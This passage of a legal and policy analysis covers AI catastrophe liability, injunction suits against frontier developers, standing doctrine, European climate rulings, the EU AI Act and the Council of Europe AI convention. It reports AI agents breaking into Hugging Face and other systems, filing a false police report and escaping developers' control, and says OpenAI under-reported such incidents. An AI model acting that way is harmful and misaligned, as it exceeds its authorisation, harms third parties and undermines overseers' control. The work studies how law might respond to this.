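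Lawyers and safety researchers can also disagree about caps on liability, because a cap affects compensation and deterrence differently. Suppose a statute limits a developer's liability to $50 billion and requires insurance for the full amount. If the $10 trillion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the cap reduces the developer's expected liability from $1 billion to $5 million. Someone who wants to prevent the attack will find $5 million far too low. A lawyer for the victims might accept the cap, because an insured $50 billion is worth more to them than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company.

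Causation is hard to prove when an attacker has used three companies' models and nobody can tell which one provided the decisive help. Under the ordinary rule, the victims may lose against all three. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug although she could not identify which had made the pills her mother took, and divided the damages by market share. A court could similarly divide damages by how much each model raised the chance of an attack. That would give every developer the right incentive, but some would pay for deaths they had not caused, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability exists to repair wrongs.

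A near-miss award gives the company the same incentive whoever receives the money. Several American states already take a share of punitive damages, and a state could spend its share on safety research or pandemic preparation, which would benefit the people the company had put at risk. But the state cannot take everything, because the injured people and their lawyers need a reason to bring the case. In the clinical trial, a 10% share of the punitive damages would give each participant $2 million and leave $1.8 billion for the public.

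## Lawsuits that ask a court to stop a future harm

Even Weil's near-miss award can be made only after someone has been hurt. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to act sooner by ordering five companies to stop developing the most advanced AI. They want an injunction instead of damages, so the judge would have to decide whether the law lets a court stop this work to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

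### The complaint against five developers

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

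- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them;
- putting a model into use when it could cause a catastrophe;
- putting a model into use when it breaks into other people's computers;
- putting a model into use when its developer may be unable to contain it.

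Only the hacking is clearly forbidden by an existing statute, and no American statute bans building a superintelligence. The groups therefore also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the right to clean water or safe roads.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July break-in and then alleges further incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The groups say the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

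According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the order would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

### Turning a probability into a legal claim

A safety researcher would argue for the same freeze by citing the number of expected deaths it could prevent. California law does not forbid conduct just because its expected death toll is high, so the groups' lawyers had to find a legal counterpart for each part of the argument.

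| Safety argument | Legal claim |
|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe is too high | The companies' own leaders have said so, and they carried on |
| The victims could be anyone | The conduct is a public nuisance |
| Certain capabilities are dangerous | Building or deploying systems with them is an unlawful business practice |
| Developers should stop | The court should issue an injunction |

The executives' own estimates matter most here. The groups cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". Courts generally let plaintiffs use a party's own statements against it. The groups can therefore avoid much of the dispute over whether a figure like 25% is falsely precise, because a company that calls the number baseless has to explain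 why its chief executive said it.

The estimates are still weaker evidence than the groups need. Altman made that remark before OpenAI existed. Amodei's figure has no date attached, does not define "badly" and covers AI as a whole, not any one company's next model. It is good evidence that Anthropic knew of a danger, but weak evidence of how much danger a particular act would add. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, found the evidence of AI systems getting round safety controls credible and the existential claims speculative. If the tactic works, executives whose honest estimates end up in lawsuits will probably stop giving them.

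### The narrower suit against OpenAI

Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers on the November complaint, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September for his own organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). In that suit, which concerns past conduct, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.

OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the agents. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with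 landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and July will matter a great deal to whether LASST can prove this. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST mainly wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI could obey that order and still train larger models, but Whitmer hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

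### Standing in state and federal court

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff for the July break-in, and Whitmer said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action. But a plaintiff normally cannot sue over someone else's injury. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges.

LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that such a loss counts if the organisation was pursuing a genuine existing mission and did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit.

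The four groups in the November case also need to show a loss of this kind and connect it to the practices they want stopped. Time spent responding to a break-in clearly results from the break-in. A charity would have more trouble showing that a company's plan to build superintelligence cost it money, even if it has spent years campaigning against the plan.

Federal courts are stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge government surveillance because the injury they feared was not "certainly impending", and they could not create standing by spending money to protect themselves against it. In 2024 it also rejected a claim by doctors' groups that they had standing to challenge the regulation of an abortion drug because opposing it had diverted their resources. These rules do not bind California's courts,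 which is a good reason to sue there.

A federal appeals court once accepted a small probability of harm as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group with nearly 500,000 members challenged a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 for each person, so the court expected two to four members to develop it. If each member's risk is independent, the chance that at least one gets skin cancer as a result is about 92%.

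The same calculation works badly for an AI catastrophe. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone implies 5,000 expected deaths among those 500,000 members, far more than the chemical would cause. But there is a 99% chance that the disaster kills none of them. Someone comparing expected deaths would call the AI risk much worse, but a judge looking for an injured member would find the chemical case easier.

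State attorneys general avoid most of this problem because they sue for the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June, using its power to enforce consumer law in the public interest. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

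California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, using the same two legal theories as the nonprofits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to more than 80 when speaking to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted every incident as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000 per defendant, so a court order to change its practices would matter far more to OpenAI. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson accused Bonta of singling out one company over a problem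 that every major laboratory has identified.

### How likely and how soon the harm must be

A judge who accepts that the plaintiffs may sue must still decide whether the danger is real enough to justify an injunction. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, because a "speculative fear" of future harm was not an injury. A suit against an AI company would differ because several of the companies' leaders say their own systems may not be safe, whereas CERN's physicists said the collider was safe.

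Courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical-waste site above an old coal mine and remove the waste. The majority thought serious injury was highly probable. A concurring judge would have accepted a lower probability if the possible harm was grave enough, which is close to how safety researchers reason.

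LASST and Bonta have an easier task than the November plaintiffs, because a past break-in is evidence that another may follow. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that a similar attack is unlikely because it has since isolated its test environments better and added monitoring. The November plaintiffs have to argue that hacked websites are evidence of a risk of human extinction, and a court could believe everything they allege about the websites without accepting that conclusion.

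If they ask for a freeze before trial, the judge will also have to weigh the cost of being wrong in either direction. Posner, as a judge, wrote a formula for this in a 1986 case about medical supplies. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × (harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant if it grants),

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Suppose the freeze would cost the companies $20 billion, and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion attack while the case is pending. The expected harm from refusing is then $10 billion, so P must be greater than two-thirds. With a 10% chance of winning, the groups would need to show an expected harm of more than $180 billion. California judges don't have to use this formula, but they too weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm on each side.

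California also normally requires a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. No charity could post a $20 billion bond. The requirement does not apply to public officials or to permanent injunctions issued after trial.

The groups have a stronger argument that damages would be inadequate, which is one of the usual conditions for an injunction. They quote a securities filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

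### What an order would forbid

A company that disobeys an injunction can be fined for contempt, so it has to know exactly what the order forbids. An order against "recursive self-improvement" might cover only a model that designs its successor, or it might also cover an engineer who uses a chatbot to fix one line of training code. "Superintelligence" is no easier to define. A judge who sympathised with the groups would probably order something more specific. For example, the order could ban training runs above a certain size until an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards, which would amount to a licensing requirement administered by the judge.

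LASST's order has the opposite weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from *knowingly* entering other people's computers, but OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days later. Unless willful blindness counts as knowledge, the same accident could happen again without OpenAI breaking the order. An order requiring OpenAI to keep its production safeguards on during cyber tests would be easier to enforce and would probably prevent more harm.

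Even a perfectly drafted freeze would bind only the companies in the case. Their competitors in China and elsewhere could continue, so whether the freeze makes the world safer depends on how careful those competitors are and how far behind they are. Someone who wants to lower the total risk has to consider these questions, unlike a plaintiff suing over an injury.

### Whether judges should decide

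California courts may decline to hear an unfair-competition claim if it would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. The companies are likely to ask courts to decline. They have a serious argument, because a judge hears from the parties but not from the patients waiting for a new drug or the soldiers who may face a foreign AI system. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also reported that some lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

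The groups can answer that nobody else is deciding. Congress has passed none of the licensing bills, and the groups protest in their complaint that no other industry may treat developing products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. California's legislature also wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of misconduct. These arguments support a limited order better than a freeze. A judge can decide whether a company tested a hacking agent carelessly, but has no special ability to decide whether humanity should build superintelligence.

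Judges could also receive contradictory requests. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported on a case in which AI users in two states argue that four of the developers, all but Meta, broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down together. One set of plaintiffs therefore wants the companies to stop, while another says that even agreeing to slow down is unlawful. If a court ordered each company to slow down, the slowdown would at least not depend on an agreement between competitors.

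### The climate rulings in Europe

European judges have already ruled on climate change, a danger that everyone shares, that lies partly in the future and that no single defendant causes. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, did not have to show an injury of its own, because Dutch law let foundations sue to protect the interests of others.

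The court started from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which oblige a state to protect people from a "real and immediate" risk. It held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm is decades away. It also held that the state owes this duty to the whole population as well as to identifiable individuals. The court took the 25% target from international climate science and agreements that the Netherlands had accepted, and let the government choose how to meet it.

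The Dutch government argued that the Netherlands' share of world emissions was too small to matter. The court replied that each state must do its part, since otherwise every state could make the same excuse. AI developers make a similar argument when they say their model adds little marginal risk because a rival's model would create the danger anyway.

*KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) extended this reasoning to all the countries bound by the Convention. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves, and four of its members sued Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the four members' individual claims because climate change did not affect them severely enough to set them apart from other people. But it let the association sue, reasoning that collective action may be the only practical way to defend people against a shared danger.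 The association did not have to prove that better policies would have prevented any particular harm, only that they would have had a real prospect of reducing it. The court found that Switzerland had violated the Convention, partly because it had never calculated how much carbon it could still emit.

These rulings suggest that a court can impose a duty to prevent a probable harm without naming a future victim. They would help the San Francisco plaintiffs less than the plaintiffs might hope, because both courts ruled against governments, under human rights that have no close American equivalent. In 2020, in *Juliana v. United States*, a federal appeals court accepted that climate change had injured some of the young plaintiffs but dismissed their case because it thought a judge could not design and supervise a national climate policy. In Europe, companies have also been harder to bind than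 governments. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but could not find a percentage that applied to a single company.

The evidence in climate and AI cases differs even more. Thermometers already record global warming, and governments had approved the scientific reports that the Dutch judges relied on. For AI, specialists and skilled forecasters gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of eight, and no international body has set a limit that a judge could enforce. The closest AI equivalent to the climate cases would be a European association suing its own government for failing to regulate frontier AI. The court could not take a target from the science, but it could fault the government for never having set one, as the European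 Court of Human Rights faulted Switzerland for having no carbon budget.

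## How product safety and fundamental rights were combined in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers frontier models, software that screens job applicants and AI in machines such as lifts. Its drafters started from EU product-safety law, then added rights for the people AI systems affect, and finally added rules against large-scale disasters. Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as built on the product-safety regime, with later provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from it.

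### How EU product-safety law works

A lift passes through five steps:

1. Legislators write essential requirements in general terms. For example, a lift must have a device that stops the car from falling freely.
2. European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards that specify how the brake must perform and how to test it. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard, regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows it has met the requirement.
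3. Somebody checks the lift against the requirements, which is called conformity assessment. Makers of low-risk products do this themselves. For riskier ones, including lifts, they need an independent inspector known as a notified body.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which lets it sell the lift in every EU country.
5. National market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order a recall.

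Passengers take no part in any of this. If the brake fails, an injured passenger has to sue under other laws.

### Why the 2021 proposal treated AI as a product

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, had a legal reason for treating AI as a product in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power over fundamental rights. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that its internal market works. If France and Poland set different rules for the same recruitment software, its maker might need two versions, so a common rule helps trade. The Commission based the limits on police use of biometric identification on a separate treaty article about data protection.

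Using the procedure was also practical, because companies and regulators already knew it, and AI was being used in lifts, toys and medical devices that had to go through it anyway.

The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed some AI systems as high-risk. These included safety components of some regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Companies that made high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow human oversight and attach a CE mark.

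The Commission's draft was meant partly to protect fundamental rights, but it gave almost no rights to the people affected by AI systems. If an employer used recruitment software, for example, the "user" under the draft was the employer, not the applicant. An applicant rejected by the software would have had no right to an explanation or to complain. The EU's data-protection authorities called this a blind spot.

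### What Parliament added in 2023

The European Parliament voted for a long list of amendments in June 2023. The best known would have required nearly every organisation to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system, working out whom the system might harm and what to do about it. Larger organisations would have had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible. An organisation that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have been barred from using the system.

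The final version, Article 27, is much narrower. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise it and what they will do if harm occurs. The article does not require them to consult anyone or to stop if the risks are too great. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

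Parliament also added a right to complain to a national authority and a right to take that authority to court. Of these, the final Act keeps only the right to complain, in Article 85.

The final Act kept the right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Parliament's version also covered the related input data. The home-care claimant would need that data to discover that the agency had counted her absent daughter as a carer, and under the final Act she would have to use data-protection law to get it.

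### How frontier models brought in a third part

Under product-safety law, the rules depend on what a product is for. A general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack, so its maker cannot test it for one stated purpose. The problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament's amendments put duties on the developers of all such models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

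Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble gives examples that safety researchers would recognise, including help with biological weapons and models that escape human control.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens would be just over the line:

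6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and it can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the US regulator only raise its threshold. Unlike California's SB 53, the EU Act doesn't require a minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify.

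### Two systems under the final Act

The dates in the table reflect European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| | CV-screening tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Act covers it | Annex III lists software that filters job applications | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Article 51) |
| Maker's main duties | Risk management, data checks, records, human oversight, accuracy (Articles 9–15) | Notification, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, security (Articles 52 and 55) |
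| Check before release | By the maker itself (Article 43) | No approval needed |
| Who enforces the rules | Usually a national authority | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
| What an injured person can do | Demand an explanation and complain | Complain |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a private logistics company uses an AI hiring tool to cut 2,000 applications to 100, and the tool rejects a woman with a gap in her career. The tool's maker will have tested it for bias, judged the remaining risk acceptable and attached the CE mark without an outside inspector. The logistics company must have competent people supervise the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the company is using it. Unlike a city council using the same tool, the company does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment.

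The woman can ask the company to explain the tool's role and the main reasons for her rejection. She can also complain to the national authority, which must take her complaint into account. But the Act does not entitle her to a new decision or to compensation. She needs discrimination law or data-protection law for those, and data-protection law guarantees human review of an automated decision in some cases.

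If one company makes both the tool and the model behind it, the AI Office generally takes over from the national authority. Under the Omnibus, a company accused of breaking the Act can see the AI Office's preliminary findings and the case file, and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office must answer within four months when a national authority asks it to act. The Omnibus gives the woman no comparable rights, although her complaint may have started the case.

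Suppose attackers use a frontier model to release a pathogen. The developer should already have tested the model for this danger and reduced the risk. Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or recall it. Any person or organisation can report a suspected breach through the AI Office's complaint tool, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the right to an explanation would not help a survivor, because nobody made a decision about them. Any compensation would have to come from liability law.

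### Why a right cannot be tested like a brake

Many lawyers doubt that product-safety law can protect rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that product safety and fundamental rights are legal traditions with different structures, and that combining them can fail if the law does not account for those differences.

A lift's brake passes its test if it stops a falling car within a set distance, and the result should be the same whoever does the test. An engineer who tested the CV tool for sex discrimination might find that it shortlists 100 of 1,000 men and 70 of 1,000 women, so women succeed at 70% of the men's rate. That figure does not show whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages women is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The gap might be lawful if the job requires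 a lorry licence that fewer women hold, and unlawful if the tool marks people down for having worked part-time.

Equal success rates wouldn't rule out discrimination either. The tool could shortlist 100 women and still reject another because she took maternity leave. Like the home-care claimant, she would have a claim regardless of the totals.

Almada and Petit explain the difficulties using three ideas from the study of law and technology. The first is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. A standard for lift brakes may be useful for decades, but the maker of a CV tool might replace the underlying model several times a year.

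Almada and Petit also discuss the "regulatory lens", which concerns how a law frames what it regulates. A 2023 version of their paper listed a mismatch between means and ends instead. Because the AI Act frames the CV tool as a product, regulators will look mainly at its design, although the employer may have caused the harm by using a ranking as if it were a decision. Kaminski likewise criticises the choice to treat AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes.

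The last idea is institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they always have. Inspectors who have spent their careers on toys and lifts are likely to look for defective products, and few will know much discrimination law.

Rights bodies can demand documents and ask for tests, but the Act contains no separate review that could block a system on the basis of an individual's rights once it has passed its technical audit (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). *Brussels Side Effect* explains that the Act gives rights limited protection because it follows product-safety legislation, and that this undermines the EU's ambition to spread its values by having other governments copy its laws.

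Defenders' best reply is that the Act operates alongside other laws. Discrimination is still unlawful when a system carries a CE mark. The rejected woman can still sue the employer, and the records the Act requires may help her win. That answers much of the Oxford criticism, but she has to bring the case herself, and Michigan's experience suggests that few people would.

In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić argues that Article 114 now serves both to remove obstacles to trade and to build a regulated market that includes public interests, above all fundamental rights. This is a fair answer to the objection that market law should not deal with rights, but it gives inspectors no method for measuring them.

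Methods for managing risks to rights may also improve. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes them as immature compared with those for health and safety, and recommends that regulators learn quickly from experience. Experience could produce better tests for bias, but it is less likely to produce a number that a court could use to decide when bias is justified.

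Still, some rights are easier to test than others. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. An inspector can test these safeguards much as they would test a brake, by trying to produce the images and counting how often the safeguards fail. This works because making such an image without consent is almost always wrong, unlike rejecting a job applicant, which is usually acceptable.

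### Who decides what the standards require

Under the Act's essential requirements, the maker of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and achieve "appropriate" accuracy. For the CV tool, somebody still has to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, because the elected legislators did not. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards, and a maker that follows them will be presumed to have obeyed the law.

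Kaminski calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law built around softer technical standards, and thinks this structure threatens both its substance and its legitimacy. Private associations write the standards over years of meetings, to which large companies can afford to send engineers, while unions and consumer groups have far fewer people to send. The public has also usually had to pay to read the finished standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose four toy-safety standards, because they formed part of EU law and citizens have an interest in knowing the law.

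The Commission does have some control over standards. A standard gains its special legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it, and under Article 41 the Commission can write its own specifications if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. Companies also need practical instructions, and judges would not write better ones than standards bodies do. It would make sense for engineers to decide how to measure the gap between men and women, and for lawmakers and courts to decide how much of a gap is acceptable, but a standard that defines a measurement will often suggest a passing score as well.

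### The Digital Omnibus and the delayed rights

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards companies were meant to follow were also late, and many countries had not set up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, according to 高. That month Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported, and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July.

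The Omnibus moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also confirms an exception for older systems. If the maker sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems that public authorities use, the exception ends in August 2030.

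The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it before December 2027.

Other changes affect rights less directly. An equality body that wants a company's documents under the Act must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them if necessary. Organisations may reuse parts of a data-protection assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment. This saves work, but a careless organisation could use it to avoid considering rights other than privacy. FRA, the EU's rights agency, published interviews with makers and users of AI systems soon after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler regulation, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

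In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) proposed the main elements of a template for the assessment. The AI Office has since drafted an official template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The code of practice and the first enforcement

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, so these rules, which drafters added last, are in force before most of the provisions in the original draft.

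Developers can follow these rules by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting roughly a thousand participants. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer may also comply in another way. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

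The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four specified dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore still has to assess manipulation in Europe, although it dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025. Fundamental rights are not among the four, but developers must consider them when looking for further risks, so their treatment depends more on each company's judgment.

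Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €30 billion in sales could therefore owe €900 million. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small for this task, with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

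The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

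Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

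The first case could end early if the Act does not cover models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and one of the two OpenAI models in the July break-in was for internal use only. The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Stanciuc's report suggests that officials may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

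The exemption makes sense for lifts, because a prototype in a workshop endangers few people outside it, but an AI agent under test can break into a company's computers on another continent. If the Commission loses the argument, EU law will require developers to assess the models they sell, but perhaps not more capable models they keep for internal use.

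## The Council of Europe convention compared with the AI summit declarations

The EU AI Act gives people only limited protection against a model that a company builds and tests on another continent. Governments have therefore also tried to agree on AI rules with one another, through a human rights treaty and a series of summits. They negotiated the treaty through the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and produced declarations by governments and promises by companies. The treaty mostly follows the legal accountability approach, while the first two summits concentrated on preventing catastrophes.

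### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires states to have laws or other measures that put it into effect.

States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that assesses home-care claims. For other companies, a state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record, Norway chose to apply the duties directly. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name any. The EU said it would use the AI Act.

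A state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's principles are dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Their wording leaves states a lot of freedom. For example, states must take measures on reliability "as appropriate", and these "could include" requirements on quality and security.

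The provisions on remedies are more specific. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that how it works and how people use it is documented. Affected people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to an authority. The phrase "substantially informed" covers decisions in which a human took the last step, so it avoids the loophole that SCHUFA tried to use in the GDPR. When a system significantly affects someone's rights, the state must also provide effective procedural safeguards.

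The convention also regulates risk. States must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and probable the harm is. Where appropriate, these measures should require testing before first use. Each state must also consider whether to ban certain uses.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing and reducing the harms an AI system might cause. It is guidance, and no state has to use it. An agency that applied it to a home-care algorithm would start with the context, noting that the claimants are disabled and depend on the service. It would consult claimants and carers, then rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. Finally, it would write a plan to reduce the harms, perhaps by requiring a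 home visit before any care stops, and repeat the process as the system changed.

An assessor could rate a biological attack on the same four scales. It would score very high on the first three, but there would be no known victims to consult.

### Who has joined

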